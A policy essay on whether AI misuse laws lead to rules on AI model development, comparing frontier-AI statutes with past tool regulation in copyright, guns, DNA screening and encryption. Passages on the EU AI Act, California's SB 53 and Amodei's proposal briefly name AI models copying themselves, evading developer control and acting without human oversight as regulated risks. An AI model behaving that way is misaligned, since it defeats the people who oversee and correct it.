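Many investors want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that the law has traditionally judged a technology by "how it's used, not how it's made." He wrote that no general statute governs how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. The firm invests in AI companies, and rules on model development would raise their costs, so it has money at stake. In its proposal to Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z argues on behalf of startups, which it calls "Little Tech".

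Perault's argument is about half right historically. Congress never required ordinary computers to enforce copyright locks, but it did impose design requirements on digital audio recorders, VHS machines and telephone networks, and for decades it let officials require licenses for encryption exports.

On this view, misuse laws are a substitute for model laws. Other opponents fear that even rules on use will lead to rules on models, and they are wary of new AI statutes generally. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, was relieved when California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024, but he warned in *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024) that there were "still hundreds of AI-focused bills circulating through U.S. statehouses". That count includes bills on very different subjects, and Casado did not claim there that laws on use lead to laws on models. The notes to a later conversation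 with him, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, recommend applying existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law to people who break the law with AI. A state that relied only on existing law would have no AI misuse law to expand. The notes also say that regulatory uncertainty is "chilling open-source releases", which implies that the prospect of a broader law does damage even if no legislature passes it.

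The fear that misuse laws will grow into broader controls has some basis. Minnesota's nudification act and the EU's nudification ban both began as responses to a particular abuse, and both apply to general image models.

Supporters of duties on developers argue that punishment comes too late for the worst harms. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place." Imprisoning someone for starting a pandemic does not undo it, and investigators may never learn who was responsible. If a developer loses control of a model, there may be no human offender to charge, so even a well-enforced conduct rule would do little.

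Anthropic has a commercial interest too. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from rules that slow its rivals, although the same rules would also slow Anthropic.

### Which models the laws cover

The frontier laws identify models mainly by counting the arithmetic operations in their training. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

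6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than half of the 10^26 that California and New York chose.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | In force since August 2025 |
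| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, take reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
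| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A nudification app needs far less computing power. Stable Diffusion, an open image model from 2022 that many people have adapted, took about 150,000 processor-hours to train. At very roughly 10^14 operations a second, that is about 5 × 10^22 operations, or one two-thousandth of California's threshold. A company that sold only a nudification app would almost certainly fall outside every law in the table. A legislature that wanted to extend its deepfake law to the software would be unlikely to have chosen a computing threshold as the trigger.

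### How the EU came to regulate models

The EU's AI Act began with rules on use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and required companies to test and document AI systems for hiring, credit and other sensitive purposes. It had no separate duties for general models. National governments began discussing such duties in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for rules on what it called foundation models, and the final act of 2024 has a chapter on them.

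Lawmakers added the model rules partly because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot document how the developer trained it. Companies using the technology needed that information to meet their own duties, so the act requires developers to pass it on. This resembles Volokh's enforcement-need route, except that lawmakers added the model rules before the rules on use had taken effect, so there was no evidence yet that the rules on use had failed.

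This is good evidence that rules on use can lead to rules on models, but the 2021 proposal regulated lawful products, much as the EU regulates toys and medical devices, rather than misuse. Many of its duties were already at level 4. The need for information also does not explain the heaviest duties, which apply to models with "systemic risk". The act's preamble gives examples of such risk, including help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and the spread of illegal and false content. The last is ordinary misuse, but the definition of systemic risk does not depend on any criminal offense.

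Developers disagree with some experts about how much the EU AI Act requires. Article 55 obliges developers to report serious incidents, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organization LawAI, says the duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, possibly because the scope of the duty is unclear. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty more broadly.

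### A veto and a narrower law

On September 17, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two misuse bills on election deepfakes that Christopher Kohls then challenged in court. Twelve days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated AI models themselves.

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 that February. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose negligence contributed to such a disaster. The bill's findings cited the risk that future AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction, not a failure of the state's deepfake laws.

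In his veto message, Newsom partly adopted the use-based argument, objecting that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. The group published its report in June 2025, and on September 29, a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

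SB 53 omits the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the broad duty of care. It mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

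The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, such as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This list of crimes is the only obvious borrowing from the law on harmful conduct, and the crimes are centuries older than AI. The definition covers misuse by people, but none of it comes from California's laws on sexual and election deepfakes.

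The compute threshold that triggers these duties has a clearer origin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also led to screening rules for synthetic DNA, made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 adopted that threshold, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept it even after President Trump revoked the order. In May 2024, leading companies voluntarily promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 later made this a legal obligation. Screening of DNA orders similarly went from a voluntary practice to a federal requirement.

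### New York, Illinois and Texas

New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the version that passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it into line with SB 53. The agreed changes removed the prohibition, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours and will be overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator. The reasons for the law were again weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

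Illinois passed its own law on frontier developers in 2026. All three states were among the nine that had laws on sexual deepfakes before 2024. Three states picked at random from the 50 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of all being among those nine, so this overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The weak slippery-slope claim predicts it. But the three are also large, Democratic-led states that regulate technology early, and two of them have passed printer mandates or design-file laws for guns. Their politics could account for all of these laws.

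Texas has a rule on AI developers that did grow out of misuse law. A 2025 act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes. It identifies those images by citing the sections of the Texas penal code that already made them crimes. This is a level 3 rule on dedicated tools, and it applies because of the developer's purpose, whatever the size of the model. None of the frontier laws cites a misuse statute in this way.

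### Washington against the states

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. This federal pre-emption could remove the model laws described here, but most of the proposals would have left at least some misuse laws in place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Amodei opposed the moratorium, arguing that AI was changing too fast for such a long freeze. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, such as her state's ELVIS Act. She then abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove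 the moratorium.

Misuse laws probably helped the model laws here, though nobody planned it. People who wanted to protect narrow laws on children and likenesses helped defeat the moratorium, which would also have blocked SB 53, signed by Newsom three months later. This is close to Volokh's political-power route, in which an existing law changes who fights over the next one. But the moratorium had many other opponents, including governors who objected to losing their powers, and it might well have failed without the ELVIS Act.

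Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the language out of its annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order also called for a bill to override them, with exceptions for laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

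The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress made a distinction much like Perault's. They would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States could still outlaw sharing fake nudes, but Minnesota's act might be blocked because it makes a company pay when a user nudifies a picture.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that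 House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. Unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

| Date | Federal effort | Laws it would spare | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Mainly general laws that treat AI like other technology | Removed by the Senate |
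| Late 2025 | New attempt to block enforcement of state AI laws | Still under negotiation | Left out of the defense bill |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Child safety, data centers and state procurement, in the bill it requests | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws unrelated to AI development | Not enacted |

State politicians of both parties have resisted these efforts. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter written by a South Carolina Republican, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organization, has contested every federal move since December 2025. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes a broad override less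 likely in the next Congress.

Volokh argued that a constitutional bar on a broad law makes a narrow one safer to support. A federal ban on state rules for AI development could have a similar effect. A Texas legislator who feared controls on models could vote for a deepfake law knowing that the state could not go much further. The assurance would last only as long as Congress kept the ban in place, and the ban in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would expire after three years.

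### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic supported the state laws that made companies publish their safety practices, but in June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that because of the pace of progress, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient." In an essay the same month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory federal testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic opposed any override of state law without an equally strong federal law, and it wanted states to remain free to regulate matters such as child safety.

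The proposal Amodei published on November 30 is stronger again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training.
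- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of employees, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily.
- Models that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

A power to block training would amount to a form of licensing, which is level 5. In a little over a year, Anthropic has gone from supporting disclosure rules to calling for such a power. Someone who opposed SB 53 because they expected it to lead to stricter controls could fairly point to this. But SB 53 is a model law rather than a misuse law, and Amodei argues from what models can now do. His concerns are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and his argument would be the same if no state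 had ever passed a deepfake law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He said testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $50 million. Sacks had earlier told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

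The plan applies only to frontier companies, so the $50 million company would owe nothing. That resolves much of this concern, but not the suspicion about motives. As Parekh noted, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company. They may also have been relieved to see it taking risks seriously after a bad week for the stock.

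Sacks's example was the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses run for themselves. VandeHei and Allen observe that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. A law limited to frontier models doesn't cover them. If a small model contributes to a serious attack, legislators will be under pressure to lower the threshold, and Sacks's objection will be much harder to answer.

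No law imposing broader controls on AI models is close to passing. In September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to regulate themselves, and as of December 2 Congress had not passed a law requiring them to do so.

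## When did the rules move, and was the earlier law the cause?

States that regulate frontier AI models did not develop those laws from their misuse laws. In the older fields, it is harder to tell whether earlier laws led to later ones. Of the 14 cases below, eight rose on the five-level scale and six did not. For those six, the years column shows how long the law has stayed at its level or, for encryption, how long the government took to loosen it.

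| Case | Start | Highest | Years | Trigger | Chokepoint | Support; opposition | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes, Minnesota | 1 | 4 | 3 | One man's 80 or so victims | App and model companies | Victims, RAINN; xAI | Paused during appeal |
| Fake nudes, Britain | 1 | 3, arguably 4 | 11 | Cheap image generators | App and model companies | Child protection groups; little organized | Partly in force |
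| Fake nudes, EU | 1 | 4 | 2 | Grok scandal | App and model companies | Legislators; little organized | In force since December 2 |
| Copyright, US | 1 | 4 for some recorders, otherwise 3 | 202 | Digital copying | Equipment and software makers | Film and music companies; libraries, law professors | In force |
| Printed guns, New York | 1 | 4 | 7 | Cheap 3D printers | Printer sellers | Everytown, prosecutors; EFF | Sales ban from 2029 at the earliest |
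| Pathogens, US | 1 | 5 | 13 | Plague order, anthrax letters | Laboratories | Federal officials; little organized | In force |
| DNA orders, US | 1 | 4, for federally funded buyers | 35 | Laboratory demonstrations, then AI | DNA suppliers | Large suppliers; some biologists | Full effect in October 2027 |
| Cold medicines, US | 1 | 4 | 34 | Home methamphetamine laboratories | Pharmacies | Police; drug makers | In force |
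| Copy controls in computers, US | 3 | 3 (4 proposed) | 24 | Online piracy | Computer makers | Film studios; technology companies | Never took effect |
| Encryption exports, US | 5 | 5 | 17 | Online commerce | Software exporters | Intelligence agencies; software industry | Mostly lifted |
| Encrypted messages, EU | 1 | 1 (4 proposed) | 4 | Child abuse images | Messaging companies | Child protection groups; privacy groups, scientists | Under negotiation |
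| Election deepfakes, US states | 1 | 1 (2 in California) | 7 | Imitations of candidates | None obvious | State officials; satirists, X | In effect in 29 states, blocked in two |
| Lasers aimed at aircraft, US | 1 | 1 | 14 | Pilots' reports | Importers | Pilots; little organized | In force |
| Covert filming, US | 1 | 1 | 22 | Small cameras | Phone and camera makers | Victims' groups; little organized | In force |

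### Six explanations

A rise might depend on an enforcement gap, a chokepoint, a dedicated tool that lawmakers can distinguish from general-purpose ones, a shocking event, an industry that stands to gain or lose, or the absence of a constitutional or trade limit. The entries below are judgments, and several are close calls.

| Case | Enforcement gap | Chokepoint | Separable tool | Shock | Main industry | Legal limit |
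|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose** | | | | | | |
| Fake nudes, Minnesota | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loses | Undecided |
| Fake nudes, Britain | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Loses little | No |
| Fake nudes, EU | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loses little | No |
| Copyright, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Gains | No |
| Printed guns, New York | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Divided | Untested |
| Pathogens, US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Small stake | No |
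| DNA orders, US | No | Yes | No | Partly | Gains | No |
| Cold medicines, US | Yes | Yes | No | No | Loses | No |
| **Did not rise** | | | | | | |
| Copy controls in computers, US | Yes | Yes | No | No | Loses | Yes, on the agency |
| Encryption exports, US | No | Partly | No | Yes, in 2001 | Loses | Yes |
| Encrypted messages, EU | Yes | Yes | No | No | Loses | Yes |
| Election deepfakes, US states | No | No | No | Yes | Small stake | Yes |
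| Lasers aimed at aircraft, US | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Small stake | No |
| Covert filming, US | Probably | Yes | Partly | No | Small stake | No |

All eight cases that rose had a chokepoint, but so did four of the six that did not rise. A chokepoint seems to make a tool rule possible without making it likely.

Supporters of tool rules cite the enforcement gap more than any other argument, but it is a poor predictor of when the rules rise. The gap is clear in five of the eight rises and in at least three of the other six cases. For example, it was clear for lasers aimed at aircraft, yet Congress did not restrict the pointers themselves. Screening of DNA orders became a condition of federal funding even though there had been no string of unsolved attacks.

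Half of the cases in which rules expanded from misuse to the technology involved a tool made for the misuse and separable from the broader technology. No such tool clearly appears in the cases where the rules did not expand. Having a tool like this to target also affects how far the rules go. When lawmakers could describe one, they usually banned only that tool, as with wiretapping devices and most of the 1998 copyright act.

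Software blurs this distinction because a general product can contain one function with hardly any lawful use. Senator Erin Maye Quade, who sponsored Minnesota's nudification bill in the Senate, wanted companies to turn that function off. "You can still make pictures of people with purple hair," she said in FOX 9's *‘Nudification’ fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion*. xAI has conceded that it can turn the function off, but a 3D printer has no gun function to turn off. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of someone who attaches a weapon part to a model elephant, prints the whole thing and cuts off the elephant. The Minnesota and New York laws are both at level 4, but at least one company could already do what Minnesota asked.

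The pattern for dedicated tools could still be luck. If four "yes" entries fell at random among the 14 cases, all four would land among the eight rises about 7 percent of the time:

C(8,4) / C(14,4) = 70 / 1,001 ≈ 0.07

Even if none of the six explanations mattered, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is roughly a third. The cases are also hand-picked, and three of them involve the same image software.

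Shocking events explain when lawmakers act better than they explain whether the new laws control the technology itself. New South Wales restricted laser pointers soon after one dramatic attack, whereas Congress never did so in response to scattered incidents. But after a fake recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary in January 2024, states passed more laws on political messages and none on voice software. The attacks of September 2001 did not bring back encryption controls either.

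In three of the six cases where the rules did not rise, an industry that expected to lose from the proposal fought it. An industry also stood to lose in two of the eight cases where the rules did rise: Minnesota, where the act is on hold, and cold medicine, where Congress took years to close an exemption for finished pills.

Copyright is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same studios asked Congress for help several times in a decade. A bill that included a ban on lock-breaking devices stalled in 1995 and 1996, largely over whether internet companies would be liable for their customers' piracy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998). Two years later the committee approved a similar ban 18 to 0. By then telephone and internet companies had won limits on their liability, and hardware makers, whose trade association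 supported the bill, had been promised that they would not have to redesign their products. The Hollings bill of 2002 would have required them to do so, and the computer industry helped defeat it.

Legal limits played some part in four of the six cases that did not rise, but they do not consistently favor conduct rules, since courts struck down election deepfake laws at level 1. The outcome can also depend on who sues and when. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit let Minnesota keep enforcing its election deepfake law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to seek an order against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In October the court granted xAI a pause even though that company had also delayed.

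None of the six explanations accounts for lasers or covert filming. Both had a likely enforcement gap and a chokepoint, and neither faced a powerful industry or a constitutional barrier. The simplest guess is that nobody with much influence made controls on the tools a priority.

### Did sponsors argue that the earlier law had failed?

Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on nudification technology, and supporters said existing law was inadequate. During the House debate, Representative Jessica Hanson said that the state does pursue offenders but "the law is not strong enough to catch a lot of them" (Minnesota Legislature, *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*). Maye Quade said that "as of now, we have no way of stopping it" (RAINN, *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps*, 2026). At the February hearing, Megan Hurley testified that she had given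 the fake pictures of herself to her local police and the FBI, and that existing law left her "no path to justice" (Minnesota House of Representatives). She said the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act did not go far enough.

Representative Drew Roach, the only opponent, argued for staying at level 1. He said the bill would "attack a software, a manufacturer" when the state should go after the perpetrators. The House supported this tool rule almost unanimously, but on the same day it rejected a further restriction in a party-line vote. That amendment would have required age checks on pornographic websites, and Hanson said it would muddy the bill.

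The campaign for the ban also built on an earlier success. Molly Kelley testified for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, before she helped draft and promote the Minnesota bill. This looks like political momentum, but she had the same reason to campaign both times.

Congress reasoned differently about copyright in 1998. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the ban on tools for breaking copy controls "enforces the longstanding prohibitions on infringements," an unusually direct statement that a tool rule exists to serve a conduct rule. But the committee's concern was a prediction about a new technology, that owners would keep their works off the internet unless they had protection against massive piracy. It did not argue that two centuries of infringement suits had failed. The other half of the device ban, on tools for breaking access controls, enforced a conduct rule that Congress created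 in the same act, so the conduct rule did not come first.

Eleven days later, the House Judiciary Committee gave a further reason in *WIPO Copyright Treaties Implementation and On-Line Copyright Infringement Liability Limitation* (1998), which treated a ban on devices as a requirement of the new treaties. The Senate committee's report contradicts this because it recounts how the delegates dropped such a ban.

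The public case for New York's printer rule rested more on the danger of the guns than on the failure of the old law. "Illegal, 3D-printed ghost guns are homemade killing machines," Governor Hochul said in January, as Nash (2026) reported in *Gov. Hochul announces 3D-printed gun crackdown at State of the State*. That argument would be just as strong in a state with no gun laws. The argument that the old law was failing came more from the police, who worried that printers let people make guns they could not legally buy, according to Barros Farrar. District attorneys joined Hochul on stage when she presented the proposal, Newsday reported.

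Hochul signed a ban on guns without serial numbers in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York budget agreement establishes first ban on 3D-printed ghost guns*. Five years later, she also approved the broader printer rule. Legislators' votes are weak evidence of what they thought of the printer rule, because it was in a budget package that also paid for subway patrols and speed-limiting devices for repeat speeders. Hochul's signing announcement, reposted as *New York to require 3D printers to be equipped with filter software*, lists all three measures.

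### What the new laws borrowed

Minnesota's bill at first took its definition of an intimate part from section 604.32 of the state's statutes, according to track.mn's *Nudification technology access prohibited*. That section is the civil half of the 2023 deepfake act, so this is a clear example of an earlier law making a later one easier to draft. The legislature then replaced the definition with the one from the sexual assault statute, so the drafters could do without the 2023 act. The new definition also covers more of the body, which is the basis of xAI's argument about shirtless politicians.

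In 1998 both judiciary committees cited earlier rules on devices to support a ban on circumvention devices. The Senate committee called the ban "not unprecedented" and cited the 1992 ban on devices that defeat copy controls in digital recorders, a ban on satellite descramblers and a clause in the North American trade agreement. The House committee compared the bill to laws on cable and satellite descramblers. The previous year, sixty-two copyright professors had told Congress that regulating devices in the name of copyright was unprecedented. Both descriptions are fair, since the precedents came mostly from telecommunications law rather than copyright law.

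Minnesota's lawyers did much the same in 2026. Besides the copyright and gun-file rulings, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited decisions upholding a ban on guns with obliterated serial numbers and restrictions on advertising drug paraphernalia. It also quoted the Supreme Court's statement, in a 2005 file-sharing case, that suing a product's distributor may be "the only practical alternative" when the product is widely used to infringe. New York's drafters reused a penalty from a law on gun companies.

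These borrowings suggest that rules on one tool lead more readily to rules on another than rules on conduct do. A court asked to approve a ban on software can rely on a ruling that upheld a ban on DVD software, but it would find little support in a law against sharing fake nudes. Someone who fears controls on general AI models may therefore have more reason to worry about laws against satellite descramblers than about laws against sharing deepfakes.

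### Tool rules without a narrow law

Several governments have adopted tool rules without conduct rules, which suggests that conduct rules were not an important cause. Tennessee did so for cloned voices, and the federal government did so for forged identity documents and encryption exports. The EU adopted its nudification ban without waiting for member states to punish the people who share the pictures.

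Of the 48 American states with laws on sexual deepfakes, 45 have no rule aimed at nudification tools or their operators. So a rule on conduct is usually not enough to produce a rule on tools within a few years, and a rule on tools can also be made without one.

This test doesn't work for copyright or guns. Every country with film studios already had copyright law, and no American state without restrictions on printed guns has passed a printer mandate. The evidence in both fields fits slippage, where the earlier law leads to the later controls, but it also fits a common cause behind both.

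Volokh also gives a reason to be cautious about explaining laws by common causes. After a broad law passes, people easily assume that powerful social forces made it inevitable, when an earlier decision may have set its course. The select-agent list shaped the screening of DNA orders this way, by giving officials a list to screen against. Other earlier laws may have changed the form or date of a tool rule without being mentioned in the speeches.

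### Led to, or failed to prevent?

When a broad law follows a narrow one, the narrow law may have led to it, or the narrow law may have failed and the continuing harm may have led to it. Both explanations fit the same sequence of events, but they differ on what would have happened without the narrow law. If the narrow law added something, such as a definition, a lobby or a change of attitude, blocking it would have made the broad law less likely. If the pressure for a broad law came from the harm, blocking the narrow law would have left both the harm and the pressure in place.

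Volokh's enforcement-need route lies between the two, because some voters in his marijuana example want tougher measures only once there is a ban for people to flout. Hurley is much less likely to have had that motive, because she wanted the pictures of her not to exist.

A narrow law can make regulation of the tool more likely in some ways and less likely in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 victims a year and that every 100 victims add 4 percentage points to the chance that it will regulate the tool within a decade. Suppose also that a narrow law adds 5 points through ordinary slippage.

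| Policy | Victims a year | Chance from harm | Added by slippage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No narrow law | 1,000 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Narrow law that works fairly well | 700 | 28% | 5 points | 33% |
| Narrow law that hardly works | 950 | 38% | 5 points | 43% |

Blocking the effective law would raise the chance of a tool rule by 7 percentage points, and blocking the ineffective one would lower it by 3. Blocking a law that prevents 125 cases would leave the chance unchanged. On these assumptions, an opponent of tool rules should want a conduct rule that prosecutors can enforce.

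Some of the record supports the idea that removing a milder control hastens a stronger one. New Jersey's law on gun files, for example, came soon after the federal government retreated. Voluntary screening of DNA orders seemed to work for years, and during that time Congress saw no need to require it.

California's experience with guns fits less well. The state passed its printer mandate while police were recovering fewer ghost guns, though printed guns may have been a growing share of those recovered.

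A narrow law can also make harm more visible. Minnesota's lawyers used xAI's reports of child abuse images as evidence that existing laws were not enough. An older law requires companies to report such images when they find them, so it helped produce the figures that the state used to defend a newer one. If no narrow law exists, legislators who want to act may pass one first and wait to see whether it works. Blocking the narrow law could then postpone the tool rule by a few years, even if the harm eventually leads to that rule.

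### Wording that held and wording that did not

**Primary-purpose tests** have generally protected general tools. The House Judiciary Committee said that the 1998 device ban would not cover video recorders or personal computers, and 28 years later it still doesn't. The test did less to keep the law tied to piracy, because it considers whether a product's main purpose is to get past a lock, whatever the lock protects. Tom Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, stressed "the very limited scope of the device provisions" because some people like to file spurious lawsuits (Bliley 1998). Chamberlain later sued over remotes, and Lexmark sued over printer cartridges. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Intellectual Property and the Digital Economy* (1999) that the device bans were too broad and the exceptions too narrow.

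Most of the bargaining in the House had been over the ban on breaking locks, from which critics won exemptions. Tauzin (1998), a Louisiana congressman, called the Librarian of Congress's power to grant these exemptions the critics' most important contribution. Bill Herman and Oscar Gandy's *Catch 1201* explains that this power did not extend to the tools for breaking locks, which the statute bans separately. Representative Howard Coble, the sponsor, noted in *Section-by-Section Analysis of H.R. 2281* that the main device provisions passed the House unchanged.

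**Knowledge requirements** work best for individuals. New York punishes people who knowingly give gun code to someone unlicensed, and a person can usually tell whether they are doing that. A company with millions of users always knows that some of them misuse its product but rarely knows which, so Britain and the EU look at the company's precautions instead. Minnesota's act applies regardless of what the company knew or what precautions it took, which may be the act's weakest point in court. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents, reasoning that sellers would then stock only what they had inspected. A company whose image generator must never fail has a similar incentive to refuse lawful requests, though Minnesota replies that xAI's product is not speech.

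**Safe harbors**, which protect companies that meet certain conditions, have lasted when no agency could reinterpret them. The 1998 act's protection for hardware makers gave no regulator the power to add a design mandate, so Hollings needed a new statute to impose one. The FCC was able to extend the 1994 wiretap act to broadband because it could reinterpret the exemption for information services. It could not do the same with the act's exemption for encryption, which is still intact.

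The 1998 act's safe harbor protects websites that promptly remove material after a copyright complaint. Websites therefore have little reason to investigate complaints, which can leave the people who posted the material to contest doubtful ones. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, in *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006), found that about 30 percent of the removal notices they studied raised an obvious question for a court.

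**Expiry dates** favor the side that wants a provision to lapse, because that side wins if nobody renews it. The first exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks ran from October 28, 2000 to October 28, 2003, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2000), while the ban itself has no end date. Teachers and repairers must therefore keep seeking renewal of the exemptions they have won. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban, by contrast, was itself due to expire after ten years, and it did so in 2004 because Congress took no action.

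Legislators often renew expiring laws. Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. A renewal can also give supporters a chance to ask for more, as some senators did in 2013 with the law on undetectable guns. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen nevertheless argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) for a presumption in favor of expiry dates when lawmakers respond to a newly recognized risk, because they will know more later. Minnesota's nudification act has no expiry date. Its civil penalties go to organizations that serve crime victims, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. If the courts revive the act, some of the groups best placed to defend it will therefore have a financial reason to do so.
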